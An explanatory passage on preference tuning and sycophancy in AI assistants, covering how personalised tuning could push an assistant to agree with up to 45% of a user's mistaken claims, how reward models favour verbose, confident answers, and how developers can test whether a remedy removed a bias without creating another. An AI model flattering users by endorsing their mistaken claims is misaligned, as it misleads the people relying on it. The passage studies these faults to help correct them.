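They can also select for each person's preferences instead of the market's by training an assistant on one person's reactions. The arithmetic of preference tuning then applies to that person alone. Suppose half of users reward agreement by 0.2 and the other half penalise it by the same amount. In a shared assistant, these would cancel out, so tuning would not make it more agreeable. With β at 0.1, personal versions that started by agreeing with 10% of mistaken claims would end up agreeing with 45% for the first group and about 1.5% for the second. The people who most enjoy agreement would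 get the most of it, because other users' preferences would no longer offset theirs.

A control that the user sets is less risky than one that adjusts itself, because the user knows about the change and can reverse it. Based on the distinction in OpenAI's rules, an assistant can reasonably infer that someone wants shorter answers, but it shouldn't infer from a few happy reactions that they want fewer objections.

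Automatic personalisation also isn't very accurate yet. Ghate and colleagues gave reward models and AI judges profiles of invented users, containing about 200 statements about their values and four about their preferred styles. Even the best chose the answer suited to the user in less than 75% of cases. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%, so the hard part was working out which parts of the profile mattered. An assistant trained on such judgements could end up with much the same verbose, confident style for everyone, because these reward models favour it by default.

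### How to judge a remedy

A developer checking whether a remedy worked should also measure traits the remedy didn't target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, along with correctness. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting preference training and found that none reported enough evidence to show that its correction removed a bias without creating or worsening another. Twelve showed that the trained assistant improved but didn't check a defined set of other traits.

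The developer should run these tests on answers from the newly trained assistant. A reward model can look unbiased on a fixed set of answers because that set contains few of the faults the assistant will later learn to produce for higher reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only from a fixed set can always distinguish a real fix from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects it, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

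Averages over many prompts can mislead too. One published correction cut the typical correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts combined. But when the researchers compared answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now tended to give shorter ones higher rewards, and in three of them length mattered more than it had before the correction. Training compares an assistant's possible answers to the same prompt, so the same-prompt result is the one that affects its style.

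Tests need new prompts because a model may learn only the form of the training examples. An assistant that resists "as a doctor, I believe" might still give in to "my doctor told me". Tests should also include requests where the unwanted trait is useful, such as a question that needs a long answer or one where the user is right. Otherwise, a model that always answers briefly or always disagrees would pass.

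The developer then needs to repeat the tests for the next generation of models, since the same reward model can affect a different starting model differently. For this reason, Lamparth and colleagues advise trying a remedy on at least two models from different families. The standard also has to stay fixed, because if each release may be up to two percentage points more sycophantic than the one before, five releases could add ten points without failing a check.
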